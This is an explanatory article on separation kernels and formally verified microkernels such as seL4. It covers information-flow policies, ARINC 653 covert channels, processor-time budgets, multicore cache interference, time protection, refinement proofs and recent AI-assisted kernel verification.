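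The six conditions forbid all communication, so the declared channels need special treatment. The 1982 paper drops condition 2 for particular cases, such as the encryption partition writing to its channel to flight control. The 1981 paper "cuts the wires" instead. A software channel is a shared object, such as a buffer X that one partition writes and another reads. The verifier replaces X with two unconnected buffers, one for each partition, and proves that the partitions are now completely isolated, which means X was the only connection between them. This method is elegant but indirect, since the proof concerns a modified kernel and not the one in use, and Rushby conceded that some readers might find the argument specious.

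Rushby also deliberately left time out of separability. He compared the outputs that a partition sees only after collapsing repeated values, so 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 counts as 1, 2, 3. A partition therefore passes the test even if it waits longer because its neighbour is busy, or never gets the processor back. A covert channel is an information path that the designer did not declare. Separability rules out covert storage channels, in which one partition changes stored data that another can observe, but not timing channels, in which the signal is how long something takes.

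### Proving that only declared flows exist

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer published a more general definition, noninterference. Repeating any run of the system without any of the actions by partitions that may not influence partition P should not change what P can observe.

The drone needs a refined version of noninterference. Genuine commands start at the radio, so deleting all the radio's actions would change what flight control sees, even in a secure system. But letting the radio influence flight control without restriction would defeat the purpose of the encryption partition. Intransitive noninterference keeps a radio action only if the encryption partition acts after it, so flight control can learn about the radio only through the encryption partition. Zhao, Sanán and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning About Information Flow Security of Separation Kernels with Channel-based Communication*,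 used this version to analyse avionics kernels.

*A Separation Kernel Formal Security Policy* (Greve, Wilding and Vanfleet, 2003) defines a condition on memory that allows for communication between partitions. The policy divides memory into segments and assigns segments to partitions. Each segment m has a fixed list of the segments that may directly affect it. Let D be the segments on that list that belong to the partition now running. After one step, the new contents of m may depend only on its old contents, the contents of the segments in D, and which partition is running. Formally, if two states of the computer have the same partition running and the same contents in m and in every segment in D, then m must also have the same contents in both after one more step.

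Suppose m is flight control's command inbox, and its list contains one segment of the encryption partition, the outgoing buffer. While the radio partition runs, D is empty, so nothing in the radio's memory can influence the inbox. While the encryption partition runs, only the outgoing buffer can influence it. The keys could reach the inbox only if the encryption software first copied them into that buffer.

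Greve and colleagues tested whether their condition was useful by using it to prove that a firewall works. The firewall is a partition that puts only harmless data in an outbox, and no other partition can write to the protected partition. A theorem prover confirmed that sensitive data never enter the protected partition if these assumptions and the kernel's condition hold. The proof divides the work as Rushby wanted, with registers and interrupts left to the kernel and sensitive data left to the firewall.

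The condition is weaker than Rushby's second one in a way that matters for safety, because it limits what a change may depend on but does not forbid the change itself. A kernel that erased the command inbox every time the radio partition ran would satisfy it, because the erasure would not depend on anything in the radio's memory. Greve and colleagues wanted some of this latitude, for example to allow counters that advance on their own. They also left start-up outside the theorem, so a separate argument must show that the computer starts with the right lists. Alves-Foss and Taylor (2004), in *An Analysis of the GWV Security Policy*, found further ambiguities in the policy.

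### ARINC 653 partitions and ports

ARINC 653 is the aviation industry's standard for operating systems that let software from different suppliers, and of different criticality, share a computer. *Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels* (Zhao, Sanán and colleagues, 2017) counts 57 services in the standard's core part. The designer fixes the partitions and their connections when building the system. The kernel runs each partition at set times, and within a partition the highest-priority ready process runs.

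Partitions exchange messages through ports. A channel links a source port to one or more destination ports, in one of two modes. In sampling mode, a source can have several destinations, and each new message overwrites the previous one. This suits a quantity like airspeed, where only the latest value matters. In queuing mode, a source has only one destination, and messages wait until the receiver takes them, which suits commands. If the queue is full, the sender waits or gets an error. The standard does not allow the kernel to discard the message.

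The standard also requires health monitoring, which handles faults such as an illegal memory access, a division by zero or a missed deadline. The designer sets the responses in advance, according to how far each fault reaches. For a fault in one process, the application can supply its own error handler. For a fault that affects a whole partition, the kernel can stop or restart that partition, and for a fault in the computer itself, it can shut down or reset the whole computer. The drone's kernel could restart a crashed radio partition while flight control carried on. But health monitoring catches only faults that the system can recognise, so it would miss a wrong motor speed that flight control delivered on time.

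### Covert channels in a safety standard

The ARINC 653 standard was designed for safety, but some kernels that follow it must also protect confidential data. Zhao and colleagues therefore wrote a formal model of much of the standard and tried to prove for each service that information flows only where the designer allows it. Wherever a proof failed, they looked for a leak. They then read the source code of VxWorks 653, a commercial kernel, and of XtratuM and POK, which are open source. The model and proofs took about twelve person-months and revealed six covert channels.

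| Covert channel | Standard | VxWorks 653 | XtratuM | POK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender can tell whether a queue is full | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No check on who owns a port | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Partitions share one set of port numbers | Possible | Yes | No | No |
| Scheduling depends on what partitions are doing | No | Possible | Possible | No |
| Partitions share one set of process numbers | Possible | No | No | No |
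| No check on who owns a process | Yes | Yes | No | No |

To see how the first channel works, suppose an unclassified partition may send messages to a secret one, but the secret partition may not send any back. Malicious code in the unclassified partition fills the queue. Malicious code in the secret partition then removes one message to signal a 1, or leaves the queue full to signal a 0. The unclassified code tries to send another message, which succeeds if the bit is 1 and fails if it is 0.

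Zhao and colleagues closed this channel in their model by letting the kernel discard messages when a queue is full, without notifying the sender. However, a command can then be lost without anyone noticing. Their 2015 paper considers the alternatives, but an unlimited queue would let one partition use up the memory, and blocking the sender would break their model's rule that communication never blocks a partition. Since the leak requires malicious code at both ends and a secret worth stealing, the standard's choice still looks right for most flight controls.

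The missing ownership checks are more alarming because they also allow direct interference, though Zhao and colleagues class them as covert channels. In VxWorks 653, the functions for using a port did not check whether it belonged to the calling partition, and the functions that start, stop and suspend processes did not check ownership either. A hijacked radio partition on the drone could guess the number of the port that the encryption partition uses to send commands, and send its own command through it. It could also stop the flight-control process. In seL4, which uses capabilities, guessing a number would not give the partition access.

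The evidence against VxWorks 653 is firmer than the evidence against the standard. According to the 2017 paper, the standard's services for sending messages lack the ownership check, but Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the send service for queues must fail if the port is not in the current partition. The code review was manual and covered the single-core version of VxWorks 653 release 2.2. The researchers described possible attacks but did not report carrying any out.

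Shared numbering leaks much less information. If the kernel numbers all new ports in one sequence, each partition can work out how many ports the others have created, but an attacker has to use up the available numbers to send a single bit.

### The American protection profile and its withdrawal

Governments have tried to certify separation kernels under the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which laboratories evaluate the security of products. Its assurance levels run from EAL1 to EAL7. A protection profile sets out the requirements for one type of product, and in 2007 the US National Security Agency issued one for separation kernels, the *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness*. *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited* (Levin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2010) describes it as the first "high robustness" product profile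 that the US government had approved. The NSA profile covers information flow between partitions, covert channel analysis and hardware testing. It also applies least privilege inside partitions, with rules for individual programs and resources.

Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B passed the first evaluation in 2008. According to *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008), a report by NIAP, which runs the American scheme, the result applied to one version of the software on one circuit board. No device drivers ran in privileged mode. The evaluators had to devise many methods themselves because the profile went beyond the existing guidance. They also assumed that programs on the system would be trustworthy enough, given the secrets they could reach, to outweigh the risk that they would use any remaining covert channels. That assumption excludes the malicious code that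 Zhao and colleagues later considered.

As the 2008 report states, the profile's requirements did not match any standard assurance level. NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011) for a later version nevertheless lists the level as "EAL 6+, High Robustness".

The NSA withdrew the profile later in 2011. NSA's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* cites difficulties with maintaining assurance, scalability, cost and complexity on "complex commodity platforms". Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020) reports that the agency still called separation kernels a sound choice and advised manufacturers to consult the profile. But the NSA stopped supporting the certification of operating systems by themselves and asked for evidence about whole systems. This is reasonable, because in Rushby's design the kernel leaves the security policy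 to other components.

In 2020 two competitors were still arguing about the certificates. Markus Jastroch of SYSGO, which makes the PikeOS kernel, told Aviation Today that to the company's knowledge nobody had maintained them since 2011, so any flaws discovered later remained in the certified versions. Richard Jaenicke of Green Hills called this technically correct but irrelevant. He said that Green Hills updates the product for its customers and that the public catalogue of vulnerabilities had no entries for INTEGRITY-178. The lack of entries is weak evidence of security because few outsiders can examine the product, and Heiser lists INTEGRITY among the kernels with critical vulnerabilities, without saying which version. In Europe, a project called certMILS has since drafted its own profile. Schulz, Hohenegger and colleagues discuss it in *MILS Community Feedback on the Separation Kernel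 Protection Profile Draft*.

### Fixed plans and changing ones

A fixed plan makes proof easier. Greve and colleagues could give each segment a permanent list of influences because nothing changes the list while the system runs. In a microkernel, processes pass capabilities to one another, so a verifier has to consider every arrangement that delegation could produce. A fixed plan is also easier for people to review because one configuration file lists all the permitted channels.

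Fixing the configuration in advance wastes resources, because an idle partition keeps its memory and, under ARINC 653, its share of processor time. Adding a program means changing the configuration and, on an aircraft, producing new evidence for the regulator. This approach would not work for a phone, whose owner may install new apps every week.

Separation kernels are not necessarily smaller than microkernels, because their designers don't have to follow the minimality principle and may include any service that they can keep from leaking information between partitions. For instance, an ARINC 653 kernel may manage the processes inside each partition, while XtratuM leaves them to software in the partition.

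Engineers often combine the two designs. A microkernel can act as a separation kernel if its first process sets up the partitions, gives each one capabilities only for its own memory and declared channels, and leaves no process able to change the arrangement. *From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) proved that seL4 enforces a fixed flow policy when configured this way. A partition can also contain a complete operating system. The drone's radio partition could run Linux, which would start and stop programs freely but use only the memory and ports the designer assigned to it before take-off.

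## Guaranteeing processor time

Flight controls need a kernel that can take the processor back from other partitions as well as isolate memory. A hijacked radio partition on the drone cannot change flight control's memory, but if it keeps the processor busy, motor commands arrive late, and a late command can crash the drone just as a wrong one can. Separability does not cover time, so it does not rule out this failure.

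Priorities alone cannot guarantee that each task gets the processor time it needs. *Scheduling-Context Capabilities* (Lyons, McLeod and colleagues, 2018) describes an autonomous aircraft whose flight control runs ten times a second and whose network driver has to respond much more often. The driver is more urgent, but flight control is more important, since the aircraft can tolerate a few lost packets. Packets may be lost whenever flight control runs if it has the higher priority, but if the driver has the higher priority, a flood of packets can stop flight control from running at all.

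### Fixed time windows in ARINC 653

Under ARINC 653, each partition runs in fixed time windows within a "major frame", a schedule that repeats for as long as the computer is on. The designer works out in advance how often each partition must run and how long it can take at worst. Xen Project's *What is the ARINC653 Scheduler?* gives an example with three partitions, which need 1 millisecond (ms) in every 5, 2 ms in every 6, and 3 ms in every 10. The major frame lasts 30 ms, the least common multiple of the three periods. If these are the drone's partitions, the following schedule works:

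| Partition | Needs | Windows in each 30 ms frame (start–end, in ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Flight control | 1 ms in every 5 | 0–1, 6–7, 10–11, 16–17, 20–21, 26–27 |
| Encryption | 2 ms in every 6 | 1–3, 7–9, 14–16, 18–20, 24–26 |
| Radio | 3 ms in every 10 | 3–6, 11–14, 21–24 |
| Idle | – | 9–10, 17–18, 27–30 |

Each partition gets its full time in each of its periods. For example, the encryption partition's periods start at 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24 ms, and each contains one 2 ms window.

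When a window ends, a timer interrupt returns control to the kernel, which starts the next partition. A radio partition stuck in an endless loop therefore wastes only its own 9 ms per frame. If a scheduled partition is missing, the scheduler described in Xen Project's *ARINC653 Scheduler* leaves that partition's window idle, so the other partitions still run at their usual times.

Fixed windows make timing predictable, but they can delay work. A packet that arrives just as the radio's window closes at 24 ms has to wait until 33 ms, in the next frame. The windows must also be long enough for the worst case, which Lyons and colleagues say can take orders of magnitude longer than the typical case, so most of the reserved time may go unused.

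### Processor time as a budget

Lyons and colleagues gave seL4 a more flexible mechanism, the scheduling context. This kernel object contains a budget C and a period T, and a thread can use at most C of processor time in every T. A thread without a scheduling context cannot run. The kernel always picks the highest-priority thread that is ready and has budget left, so a designer can give an urgent driver a high priority without letting it take over the processor. Any process with spare memory can create scheduling contexts, but each starts with a budget of zero, and only the holder of a special capability can raise it.

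If the kernel refills budgets at fixed times, a thread can exceed its share. Suppose a thread may use 2 microseconds (µs) in every 10, and the kernel refills its budget at 10, 20 and 30 µs. The thread could wait until 8 µs, run until the refill at 10, and continue until 12, using 4 µs in a row. seL4 prevents this by returning used time only after a full period has passed, so the thread gets at most 2 µs in any 10 µs interval. The kernel can track only a limited number of pending refills. Beyond that limit it discards unused budget, so the thread loses some time, without harming other threads.

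Processor time is harder to account for when programs share a server. Suppose flight control and a less important telemetry program use the same logging server. If the server had its own budget, telemetry could use all of it with a stream of requests. In seL4, a caller can lend its scheduling context to the server along with the request. The server then runs on the caller's budget until it replies, so logging for telemetry uses telemetry's budget.

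But telemetry's budget may run out halfway through a request, leaving the server stuck while flight control waits. The kernel can report this to a handler program, which may abandon the request and make the server available again. Flight control then waits at most the largest budget of any other caller, plus cleanup time. This works only if the server is written so that a request can be abandoned without corrupting the log.

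The same handlers let designers recover some of the time that fixed windows waste. A critical thread can start with a budget sized for normal conditions. If it overruns, a handler gives it a larger emergency budget and lowers the priority of less critical threads. Those threads usually get more time under this scheme, but the handler becomes part of the trusted computing base for the critical thread's deadline.

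### A control loop beside a network driver

Heiser illustrates budgets with a control loop that needs 20 ms of processor time in every 100 ms. The loop shares the processor with an Ethernet driver that has a higher priority and a budget of 2 µs in every 10 µs. An attacker could flood the network so that the driver always uses its whole budget.

1. A period of 100 ms contains 10,000 intervals of 10 µs. The driver gets at most 2 µs in each, or 20 ms in total.
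2. This leaves 80 ms for the control loop, which needs only 20.
3. If the loop takes R ms from start to finish, the driver uses a fifth of that time, so R = 20 + 0.2R, and R = 25. The loop finishes after 25 ms, 75 ms before its deadline.

Without the budget, the flood could take all the processor's time. If the priorities were reversed, the driver might wait 20 ms for the loop to finish and could lose packets in the meantime.

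The calculation leaves out the kernel's own time. The loop and the driver together need at most 40 ms in every 100 ms, leaving 60 ms. If the driver starts 10,000 times in those 100 ms, the kernel can spend up to 6 µs on each start, including the switch back to the loop. That is plenty for a typical switch, since seL4 completes a whole message and reply in about a third of a microsecond on a 3 GHz Skylake processor.

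A guarantee has to allow for the slowest case, however, and seL4 usually finishes its current operation before it responds to a timer. Lyons and colleagues put the precision of its scheduler at twice the kernel's worst-case execution time, a proven upper bound on how long the kernel can take. Enforcing a 2 µs budget accurately would require that bound to be well under 1 µs, so Heiser's microsecond figures are better read as an illustration than as settings for a real system.

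### How long the kernel can take

Measurements cannot establish a worst-case execution time, because testers may never trigger the slowest path. Analysts calculate a bound instead, in four steps:

1. They extract all possible paths from the kernel's compiled code. The source code would not do, because the compiler changes it.
2. They find the maximum number of times each loop can run and rule out impossible paths, such as one that needs the same value to be both zero and non-zero.
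3. They assign each instruction its longest possible time, taking into account whether the data it needs could be missing from the cache.
4. A solver finds the path with the greatest total time.

Blackham, Shi and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to seL4 in *Timing Analysis of a Protected Operating System Kernel* (2011). Kernels with memory protection had been hard to analyse this way because they were large, had tangled code and depended closely on the hardware, so developers of systems with strict deadlines usually did without memory protection. In *High-assurance timing analysis for a high-assurance real-time OS* (2017), Sewell, Kam and Heiser automated the second step, finding the limits of all loops in seL4 and ruling out many impossible paths.

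The third step depends on timings from the processor's manufacturer. According to Trustworthy Systems' *WCET*, Arm stopped publishing worst-case instruction timings when it moved to out-of-order processors, which rearrange instructions as they run. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues, July 2026) adds that Arm also withheld the timings for its simpler in-order cores, but later resumed publishing those. Meanwhile, seL4 moved to 64-bit processors and gained scheduling contexts, and nobody was maintaining the analysis tool any more. The old bound no longer applied to the current kernel, and seL4 "lost any hard real-time guarantees".

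The group started again with an open-source tool called Heptane and the RISC-V architecture, which has open processor designs. Trustworthy Systems' *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4* dates the first run on the complete real-time kernel to September 2025. The kernel has only about 13,000 instructions, but a function's running time can depend on what called it, and the tool distinguishes about 110,000 such contexts. The resulting problem has 3.1 million variables, and an analysis takes about three hours.

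So far, the analysis has not produced a usable bound. It gives 21 million cycles for the slowest system call and 470,000 for an interrupt, but these figures rest on placeholder inputs, such as ten iterations for every loop and 100 cycles for every access to main memory. Sillitoe and colleagues call the results "fairly meaningless". Heiser wrote earlier in 2026 that the group had re-established the analysis, which is true of the method, but the method does not yet provide a guaranteed bound.

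To get real timings, the researchers are studying CVA6, an open-source RISC-V processor core. They simulate each of its execution units with random inputs, record the longest delay, and use a model checker to try to prove that no input takes longer. They expect to finish in early 2027. A few of the kernel's loops will still have no fixed limit, because they go through queues and tables whose size depends on the system. These loops need either a limit that varies with the system's configuration or more points at which the kernel can pause.

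### Cores that slow each other down

Fixed windows and budgets divide the time on one core, but most modern processors have several. If flight control has a core to itself, no other program can take its processor time. That core still shares the path to memory, and usually a large cache, with the other cores, so a busy program on another core can make flight control's instructions take longer.

*Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore* (Bechtel and Yun, 2019) describes programs designed to cause as much delay as possible. On a popular embedded processor, they made a victim program with its own core take more than 300 times as long to run. Giving the victim its own part of the shared cache did not prevent this. The attacking programs fill the writeback buffer, which holds modified data on its way from the cache to main memory, and the cache then stops serving the victim too.

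*Memory-Aware Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore Real-Time Systems* (2020) made such attacks more effective by directing the traffic at a single bank of main memory. One bank handles requests more slowly than several working in parallel, so the cache stayed blocked for longer. The largest slowdown on two small computers, the Raspberry Pi 4 and the Odroid XU4, was 56-fold. Caches are also divided into banks. *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (2024) describes tenfold slowdowns when attacker and victim used the same cache bank, even if their data occupied separate parts of the cache, and no slowdown when they used different banks.

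Heiser's control loop could not withstand any of these attacks at full strength. It has 80 ms to do 20 ms of work, so it can tolerate a fourfold slowdown. A tenfold slowdown would stretch the work to 200 ms, and a 300-fold slowdown to six seconds. These are extreme cases, because the attackers tuned their programs to the hardware, and a control loop that rarely needs the shared cache would slow down much less. But a hijacked radio partition could run this kind of program.

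The usual remedies limit how much the cores share:

- **Cache partitioning** reserves part of the cache for each partition. An address determines where in the cache its data can go, so the kernel can keep partitions apart by choosing which pages of memory each one gets. This "page colouring" stops partitions from evicting each other's data, but they still share buffers and banks.
- **Bandwidth limits** restrict each core's memory traffic. When a core reaches its limit, the system pauses it until the next interval, much as seL4 pauses a thread that has used up its budget. Bechtel and Yun extended an existing limiter in Linux and showed that it protected against their attacks. The 2024 paper proposes a separate limit for each cache bank. A single limit on total traffic has to be low enough to be safe even if all the traffic goes to one bank.

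Aviation authorities have had to address the problem because single-core processors are disappearing from the market. CAST's *Multi-core Processors* (2016), usually called CAST-32A, set out an approach that authorities from the Americas, Europe and Asia had coordinated, but it was not official policy. EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors (MCPs)* (2022) is formal European guidance, and FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) is its American counterpart.

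The FAA asks manufacturers to identify every "interference channel", meaning any property of the hardware or its platform software that might let programs interfere with each other, and to verify their remedy for each one that matters. The strictest standard, "robust time partitioning", requires that no partition exceed its allotted processor time, whether the other cores are idle or fully busy. If a manufacturer can show this, along with similar protection for memory and other resources, it may determine each program's worst-case running time separately. Otherwise, it must confirm the running times of any unprotected programs with all the software running together on the real processor.

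The manufacturer may skip the interference analysis and test everything together if no software on the processor is above level C and the safety analysis does not require robust partitioning. The guidance does not cover systems that move programs between cores during operation. It suggests an independent "safety net" outside the processor to catch failures within it.

Testing the final software together is a sensible check for accidental interference. It is weaker evidence that an attacker could not interfere, because the radio software in the test behaves as its developers intended.

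### Timing channels and time protection

Even when every task meets its deadline, timing can reveal secrets. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) illustrates this with two partitions that take turns on a core. The first, a spy, fills the cache with its own data. The second then runs and pushes some of that data out. When the spy runs again, it times reads of its data, and the slow reads show which parts of the cache the second partition used. Malicious code in the second partition can use this to send a message, and even encryption software that isn't malicious can leak information about its keys if its memory accesses depend on them.

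Time protection closes such channels with three measures. The kernel partitions the caches outside the core, for example by page colouring. It flushes the caches and other hidden state inside the core at each switch between partitions, so the next partition always starts from the same state. It also pads each switch to a fixed length, because flushing takes longer when the previous partition has modified more data. These measures suit partitions that take turns on a core. Partitions on different cores use the path to memory at the same time, so there is no switch at which the kernel could remove the traces they leave.

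Researchers built time protection into a version of seL4 and tested it on Arm and x86 processors in 2019. They later moved it to RISC-V with added hardware support. Proving that it works has been harder. The researchers first planned to record every address the kernel touches and show that each belongs to the current partition. But many existing proofs about seL4 assumed that certain operations change nothing, and keeping the record broke that assumption. After the researchers repaired some of the breakages, at least 685 remained. They now fix the set of permitted addresses in advance and aim to prove that the kernel's references never point outside it. In September 2026 this proof was still in progress for the simplest case, in which partitions do not communicate.

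Communication between partitions can reopen the timing channel, even when data flows only from an unclassified partition to a secret one through shared memory. The secret partition's reads change what is in the cache, and the unclassified partition can detect this by timing its own accesses. Sison reports on a 2025 thesis by Varun Sethu, who tested several solutions on seL4. Copying the data between separate buffers during the switch eliminated the leak but added 19 to 34% overhead per page. Reserving part of the cache for shared memory wastes space, since typical Arm boards can divide their cache into only 16 parts. Loading other data to push the shared data out of the cache still left a leak, because the processor chose partly at random what to replace.

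The group has since moved to an experimental RISC-V system with a cache that the kernel can partition and flush piece by piece. In September 2026 the researchers were still adding padding for those flushes, and they planned to verify communication between time-protected partitions next.

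## Proving a kernel correct

Testing can cover only a tiny share of a kernel's possible inputs, but a mathematical proof can cover all of them. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) names Kit as the first kernel whose code researchers verified directly. Kit had only about 300 lines of machine language, however, and ran on an imaginary computer. In 2009 the seL4 team completed such a proof for a practical kernel, written in C for real processors.

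### Refinement on a small example

The seL4 proof shows that the kernel's C code *refines* an abstract specification, which defines in formal logic what each system call may do. This means that the specification allows everything the code can do. A proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, checks every step.

Imagine a toy kernel that hands out four message buffers, numbered 0 to 3. (seL4 itself leaves this kind of job to user processes.) The specification keeps a set F of free buffers. A call to `alloc` may return any member of F and must remove it from the set. If F is empty, the call returns −1 and changes nothing. The C code uses an array and a counter instead of a set:

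```
int alloc(void) {
    if (count == 0) return -1;
    int i = 0;
    while (avail[i] == 0) i++;
    avail[i] = 0;
    count--;
    return i;
}
```

The two descriptions match when F contains exactly those buffers i for which `avail[i]` is 1, and `count` is the number of members of F. Call this relation R. The proof assumes that R holds before a call and shows that the specification allows the result and that R holds again afterwards:

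1. If `count` is 0, then F is empty. The code returns −1 and changes nothing, as the specification requires.
2. If `count` is above 0, then F has a member, so the loop finds a 1 somewhere and stops before the end of the array.
3. The code returns that position i. Since i is in F, the specification allows this result. Setting `avail[i]` to 0 and lowering `count` by one matches removing i from F, so R holds again.

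If R also holds at start-up, then by induction every sequence of calls gives results that the specification allows. The specification allows any free buffer to be picked, but the code always picks the lowest one, so the two need not behave identically.

Suppose the programmer forgets the line `count--`. The first four calls still work. On the fifth, `count` is 4 although no buffer is free, and the loop runs past the end of the array. A tester who stops after four calls misses the bug, but the proof fails at step 3 of the first call, because `count` no longer matches F.

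Once the proof is complete, people can reason about the specification and ignore the code. If the specification never gives the same buffer to two programs, neither does the C code. Confidentiality needs more care, because code that chose among the free buffers according to a secret value would still refine the toy specification, even though the buffer number it returned would leak the secret. A specification used to prove confidentiality therefore can't leave such visible choices open.

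### seL4's chain of proofs

seL4's proofs form a chain, in which each theorem relies on the ones before it. The right-hand column uses the drone from the earlier sections.

| Theorem | What it establishes | Example of what it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | The C code refines the abstract specification | A malformed system call that crashes the kernel |
| Binary correctness | The compiled code behaves as the proof assumes the C code does | A compiler bug that removes a permission check |
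| Integrity | A program can change only data it has authority to change | The radio partition overwriting motor commands |
| Availability | A program cannot interfere with another's access to its resources | The radio partition taking flight control's memory |
| Confidentiality | A program cannot learn information without authority | The radio partition reading the encryption keys |

A proof of functional correctness also rules out many kinds of errors that aren't named in the specification. As step 2 of the toy proof illustrates, proving that C code matches its specification requires first showing that the code stays within the bounds of its arrays. Heiser lists stack overflows, kernel crashes and corrupted kernel data among the failures that cannot occur in seL4 if the proof's assumptions hold.

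The proof of the binary is necessary because the developers compile the kernel with GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and probably contains bugs. C is also ambiguous in places, so even a correct compiler might interpret the code differently from the proof. A separate set of tools compares the binary with the C code, which removes the compiler from the trusted computing base. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists this result for 32-bit Armv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors, but not for 64-bit Arm.

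The last three theorems concern the specification itself, since a kernel could perfectly implement a specification that lets every program read every other program's memory. They apply only to systems that hand out capabilities suitably. Proofcraft (2026), a company that develops seL4's proofs, completed the set for 64-bit Arm in August 2026 by proving confidentiality. Ryan Barry of Proofcraft explained at the seL4 Summit (2026) that this was difficult because the state of virtual processors and floating-point units sits in physical registers, which can still hold one program's values after the kernel has switched to another. The proof therefore needed new techniques.

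### Why smallness saves money

The first functional-correctness proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for about 8,500 lines of C. That is roughly 24 lines of proof per line of code, and three to four lines of verified C per person per working day. The 2026 survey gives 22 person-years for the whole effort, probably mostly because Heiser's figure of 11 leaves out reusable tools and frameworks. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines.

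Proof effort grows roughly with the square of the size of the specification, according to research that Heiser cites. The toy kernel suggests why, since `alloc` is safe only if `count` is correct, and every other function that touches the buffers must therefore keep `count` correct. If each new function can affect properties that all the others rely on, the number of combinations to check grows with the square of the number of functions.

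Doubling the specification would therefore quadruple the work. HongMeng's core has 90,000 lines, about ten times as many as seL4 had. If its specification were also ten times as large, a proof at seL4's 2009 productivity would take more than a thousand person-years. This crude extrapolation fits the Huawei developers' finding that a complete proof was unsustainable.

Dividing a program of size n into k equal modules ideally reduces the verification work to 1/k, because k × (n/k)² = n²/k. Heiser calls this highly optimistic, since the modules' specifications would together be longer than the original specification. Modularity helps little inside seL4, whose functions depend heavily on one another, but it is a reason to move drivers and file systems out of the kernel so that verifiers can treat them separately.

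Heiser argues that the effort was no higher than for conventional high-assurance software, which comes with no guarantee. Even so, only a component that many products reuse could justify that effort.

### What the proofs assume and leave out

seL4's *Verification* lists what people still have to check by means other than the proof: assembly code, boot code, the machine interface, the hardware, and devices that write to memory directly. The assembly code is about 600 lines.

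Boot code matters because the toy proof and the real one both require their relations to hold at start-up. seL4's boot code must also handle different machines, some of which report their memory only when they start. At the 2026 summit, Daniel Schwyn of Neutrality proposed moving decisions about these differences out of the kernel into a separate component, which would give the verified kernel a clearer starting point.

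No software proof can prevent a hardware fault. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a translation table and give one program access to another's memory. An attacker can sometimes cause a similar error with Rowhammer, which reads certain memory rows so often that neighbouring rows change. In *Microkernel Mechanisms for Improving the Trustworthiness of Commodity Hardware*, Shen and Elphinstone ran copies of a whole seL4 system, kernel included, on separate cores. Each copy kept a running checksum of its events, and the system stopped if the checksums differed. Stopping is acceptable for a firewall, which can reboot, but a drone in flight would need something else to take over.

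The confidentiality theorem does not cover timing channels, and the proof of time protection was still incomplete in September 2026. The proofs also cover only one processor core. *seL4 in Australia*, an earlier account by the kernel's creators, explains that the multicore version is hard to verify because it is full of data races, in which cores use the same data without coordinating. Proofcraft is now extending the proofs to a simpler arrangement that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core, which may also be faster. Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney reported at the summit that the lock in the shared multicore kernel can add about 50% to the time critical operations take.

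The real-time version, which gives threads budgets of processor time, shows how long it can take to re-verify a kernel after changing it. *seL4 in Australia* predicted that its verification would be complete in early 2020. Proofcraft finished the functional-correctness proof for RISC-V on 29 June 2026 and will now port the proof to 64-bit Arm. It has not announced security proofs for this version, so a drone designer can't yet get both time budgets and proven confidentiality in one configuration.

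Until June 2026, seL4's information-flow proof required one fixed timetable, compiled into the kernel, that gave each group of programs the same time slots for as long as the system ran. The proof now also holds when the kernel switches between several timetables, which seL4 15.0.0 can do. A system can therefore use long slots while its virtual machines start and shorter ones afterwards.

### Other verified kernels and safer languages

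CertiKOS, a kernel from Yale, came with a proof of correctness for multicore systems, which seL4 still lacks. *seL4 in Australia* describes CertiKOS as a simpler and more restricted kernel that gave up performance to make verification easier. This is a competitor's assessment, but the paper also accepts that CertiKOS showed multicore verification was possible.

Hyperkernel, from the University of Washington, replaced handwritten proofs with an automated solver. Its designers removed loops of unpredictable length from system calls so that the solver could examine every path through the code. In the toy kernel, the program would have to name the buffer it wanted, and `alloc` would only check whether that buffer was free. Removing these loops makes the interface less convenient and limits what the kernel can do in one call.

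Muen, a separation kernel, has a weaker guarantee. Its developers wrote it in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language whose tools can prove that a program never divides by zero, overflows a number or reads outside an array. Muen's main guarantee is the absence of such run-time errors, although the tools can also prove functional properties. The absence of run-time errors does not rule out other faults, such as sending a message to the wrong partition.

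Rust takes even less effort because developers don't have to write proofs. Its compiler rejects most programs that could use memory after releasing it or let two threads change the same data without coordination. But a kernel has to edit translation tables and device registers, which requires "unsafe" blocks, where the programmer is responsible for preventing these errors. The compiler also does not check that a program does what it is meant to do. If a Rust version of `alloc` failed to mark a buffer as taken, it would compile and then give the same buffer to two programs.

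Developers can add the missing guarantee with Verus, which lets them write specifications for Rust code and passes most of the proof to an automatic solver. *SeVerus* (2026) notes that complex proofs still need hints from people, such as which facts stay true on each pass through a loop. One group built a complete kernel, Atmosphere, this way. *KVerus* (2026) uses AI to generate Verus proofs for Rust code that includes parts of Asterinas, another kernel.

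### AI-written proofs

Language models are well suited to writing proofs because errors are easy to detect. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, however plausible it looks, and the model can try again. During 2026, several groups used this method to verify systems code much faster than before.

The closest comparison with seL4 is xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified xv6 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026).

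| | seL4, first proof | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | About 8,500 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Human effort | 11 person-years | Two researchers, 102 days |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | 1.6 million |
| Compiled binary | Added later | Covered |
| Boot code | Assumed correct | Covered |
| Several cores | Not covered | Covered |
| Confidentiality | Added later | Not covered |

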